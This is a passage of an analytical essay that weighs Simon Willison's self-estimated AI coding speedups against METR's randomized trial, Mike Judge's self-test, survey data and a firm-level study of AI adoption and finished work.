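|---|---|---|
| Typing code | 30 | 10 |
| Reading, testing and other work | 70 | 65 |
| Prompting | 0 | 16 |
| Waiting for output | 0 | 5 |
| Reviewing and cleaning up output | 0 | 11 |
| Extra idle time | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 119 |

This developer could truthfully report typing code three times as fast, which is within Willison's range, and would still be 19% slower overall. The recordings don't show whether anyone in the trial had such a gain, because METR measured how long people spent writing code but not how long the same code would have taken them by hand.

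Idle time is easy to overlook. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruby admits to losing much of the benefit of AI by opening Facebook or X while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. Ruby thinks this happened much less during the trial, when it was easier to be conscientious.

In his March 2025 guide, Willison published the timings for a web page he built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The first session took just over 17 minutes, and the model was working for five and a half of them. In the second session the model worked for 45 seconds, but the session lasted more than ten minutes because he got distracted. The page was still quick to build, but someone who remembers only the 45 seconds will overestimate how much time AI saves.

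### Judging one's own speed

The larger problem is that Willison's figures are his own estimates. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and Rush had told Willison that this over-optimism didn't depend on the tool. If he's right, Willison can't dismiss the finding by arguing that he works differently from people who were new to Cursor.

In his July 2025 post, Willison reports the gap but leaves out that part of the reply, and he doesn't ask whether his own estimates might be wrong in the same way.

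In late December 2025, Willison wrote in a Hacker News discussion of the article *The 70% AI productivity myth* that the study had taught him that developers are "terrible at estimating their own productivity" with a new tool, and that he might be overestimating his own gains. He then offered some evidence that he wasn't. His GitHub profile showed 530 commits (recorded changes) across 46 repositories for December, the month he began using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in Claude Code, and he wrote that this "looks pretty credible to me!"

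Other people can check a count of commits, but not a feeling of speed. METR avoided measures of this kind, however, because AI can inflate them, and its own data contain an example. On AI-allowed issues, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work to take, according to Becker and colleagues, yet they were slower. A researcher who counted only lines would have reported a large productivity gain. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, since a few developers said that AI led them to do more than the issue required.

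When another user suggested that he might be an outlier, Willison agreed. He wrote that he had been pushing the limits of these tools for three years, and that in December he had deliberately given Opus 4.5 absurdly ambitious problems. The 530 commits are therefore a poor guide to what other developers could expect. December was also unrepresentative of Willison's ordinary work, since he had chosen tasks to find out how far the model could go.

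### New projects and long practice

Willison can reasonably defend his estimates, because his work differs a lot from the work in METR's trial. By March 2025 he had built 83 small tools entirely by prompting, nearly all of them single web pages, and he was adding several prototypes a week. Becker and colleagues allow that AI could bring large gains on small greenfield projects like these. Willison also had more than two years of practice with language models, while METR's developers typically had tens to hundreds of hours.

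He also claims that AI lets him finish projects he would otherwise never have started. *Speed matters* takes this idea from Jamie Brandon, a programmer who once spent about 100 hours writing a text editor. Brandon reckoned that at a tenth of the speed it would have taken 20 to 50 weeks and wouldn't have been worth doing. Willison thought this explained why language models had made him more ambitious, even though they mostly sped up a tenth of his work. METR's developers listed their issues before the coin flip, so the trial couldn't measure projects they would take on only because AI made them faster.

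In October 2025 Willison posted a quotation from the programmer Aaron Boodman that separates these benefits. Boodman estimated that Claude made expert work perhaps 15-20% faster, and claimed an "Infinity% improvement" on projects that would not have happened without it. The lower gain on expert work fits Willison's second explanation of the slowdown. But the 15-20% figure is an unmeasured estimate, and it is close to the speedup METR's developers believed they were getting when AI was slowing them down.

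The defence explains why Willison might gain more than METR's developers did, but not how much more. The trial included no small new projects of the kind he builds, so its results are equally compatible with a large or small speedup on them. The appeal to his years of practice assumes a long learning curve, which the trial couldn't test.

For projects Willison wouldn't have started without AI, there is no unassisted time to compare with. The figure of infinity per cent comes from dividing by zero, and it would be the same whether the resulting tool was useful or never opened.

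Willison's most striking comparison also depends on what he counts. In the March 2025 guide, he describes a function that would have taken him the better part of 15 minutes and that Claude wrote in 15 seconds, making Claude about 60 times as fast. But the 15 seconds leave out the time he spent writing a detailed prompt and testing the result, and he insists in the same guide that testing is the one thing a developer can't hand over. His general estimate of 2-5x is far below 60x, so he presumably allows for some of that time.

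Some of Willison's work is also on existing code. Willison (2026), in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, describes adding file uploads to Datasette, his own web framework. He had Claude write tests that several existing frameworks passed, then had it build a version for Datasette that passed them too. His second explanation suggests that AI should help least in cases like this, where an expert adds a feature to code he knows deeply. He was pleased with the result but didn't estimate the time saved. A separate figure for familiar code, like Boodman's, would be more useful to compare with METR's trial than one figure for all his typing.

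### Exhaustion and unused software

By 2026 the old estimates no longer described how Willison worked. He said an agent began writing more code than he did around August 2025, the month of his 2-5x estimate. In April 2026, he wrote in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that he hadn't typed probably 95% of the code he now produced. Because he types so little, a speedup in typing is almost no guide to his speed on the rest of the job.

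The change also makes any new estimate harder to check. To know how much time AI saved, he needs to know how long the work would have taken without it. He said on the podcast that his 25 years of experience in estimating how long work takes no longer helped, because a task he would once have expected to take two weeks might now take 20 minutes. Two weeks could still be right for doing the task by hand, but he rarely does such work by hand any more, so he has few chances to find out.

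His posts from this period are more ambivalent about productivity. On 9 February, Willison (2026) wrote about a Harvard Business Review article in which Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, reported early findings from a study of 200 employees at an American technology company. The employees used AI to work on several tasks at once, which felt productive but meant constantly switching attention and checking output. Willison recognized this from his own work, where he often had two or three projects going in parallel and had almost no mental energy left for the day after an hour or two.

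This matters for measuring speed because output per hour can rise more than output per day. Tripling one's output for two hours produces only as much as six hours at the usual pace. Willison doesn't say how much more he gets done in those hours, and he may well do other useful work in the afternoon. But a multiplier based on his best hours would overstate what he gets done in a week. METR's trial wouldn't have shown the difference either, because it recorded active working time on each issue.

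Willison has also begun to ask what the extra software is worth. On the podcast, he said he had "some very cool software that I built that I've never used". He said he could now produce a library with documentation and tests in about an hour, but he didn't quite believe in it, because when he considers other people's software, he wants them to have used it for months. On 31 May 2026 he responded to a post by David Wilson, who had listed more than 16 projects started with AI and concluded that the time was mostly wasted. Willison (2026) called this a very real problem and asked what value there was in creating projects that he abandons immediately. He also quoted people with ADHD who said that agents had helped them finish side projects for the first time, so the effect differs from person to person.

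The question is central to his defence, because work that he would never have started counts as a gain only if it is useful, and by his own account some of it has not been useful so far. He has also unintentionally suggested a rough test, in which anyone could count how many of his tools he still uses after six months.

### Other ways to measure

After reading METR's study, Mike Judge, a software developer with about 25 years of experience, ran a simplified version of the trial on himself, which Willison doesn't appear to have done. A week before reading it, Judge had told someone that AI made him about 25% faster. As Kling quotes him in *AI and Software Productivity*, he estimated how long each task would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished.

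After six weeks, Judge reported in *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) that AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21%. The result wasn't statistically significant, and he thought he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting, so the close match with METR's 19% is probably luck. He was also timing himself, and he already knew what METR had found. He was more confident that AI wasn't making him twice as fast, because such a large effect would have shown up even in a small sample.

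Judge's result doesn't contradict Willison's estimate of a 2-5x speedup, which covers only typing. That speedup would save 5-8% of his total time, too little for a trial this small to detect. The result does count against the misreading that AI multiplies a programmer's total output by 2-5. Willison has claimed far more than a doubling on some whole tasks, such as two weeks' work that might now take 20 minutes. Judge's trial can't test that claim, which dates from 2026 and concerns newer models.

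Arnold Kling, an economist, guessed that Judge was in the top 2% of developers and wasn't surprised that Claude did no better than Judge. Kling, a much weaker programmer, said he had used Claude to finish a project in a couple of weeks that would have taken him years alone. That is plausible, but it is another self-estimate, and it gives no reason to expect a large gain for an expert like Willison on work he already does well.

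Larger samples of self-reports have the same problem. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Willison's 2-5x is therefore quite ordinary for a self-report, although the survey question, unlike his estimate, wasn't limited to typing. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable people's work had become, and the medians were lower, between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected this difference. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but adds little value to the project.

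The survey gives several reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Looking back, the median respondent estimated a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. These were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. METR's staff, who knew that the trial's developers had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work.

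METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of about 1.5x to 13x for seven technical staff on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit, with the true effect on productivity substantially lower, partly because people choose which tasks to give the agent. The same problem applies to Willison's small tools. He could avoid it by flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, as Judge did, but he would then have to build about half of them by hand. Many developers refused to work that way in METR's follow-up, which weakened the study.

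The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), used records of some 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compared changes in output at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests (changes submitted for review) by 23%.

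Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted the issues and larger projects that engineering teams completed, and found only small increases that could have been due to chance. Their estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found no sign that teams were taking on bigger issues, which would have hidden a real gain. Code review held up the work, as reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent more changes back. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and its results would mislead if early adopters' output was already following a different trend from everyone else's. The averages also include engineers who barely used the tools their firms had bought.

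At these firms, a 20% rise in commits came with little or no extra finished software, which is another reason not to read much into Willison's 530. But he works mostly on his own projects and doesn't usually have to wait for a colleague to approve his code. His bottleneck is choosing among prototypes. He said on the podcast that he now often builds three for a feature where he would once have built one, and that he has no confident answer to how to pick the best.
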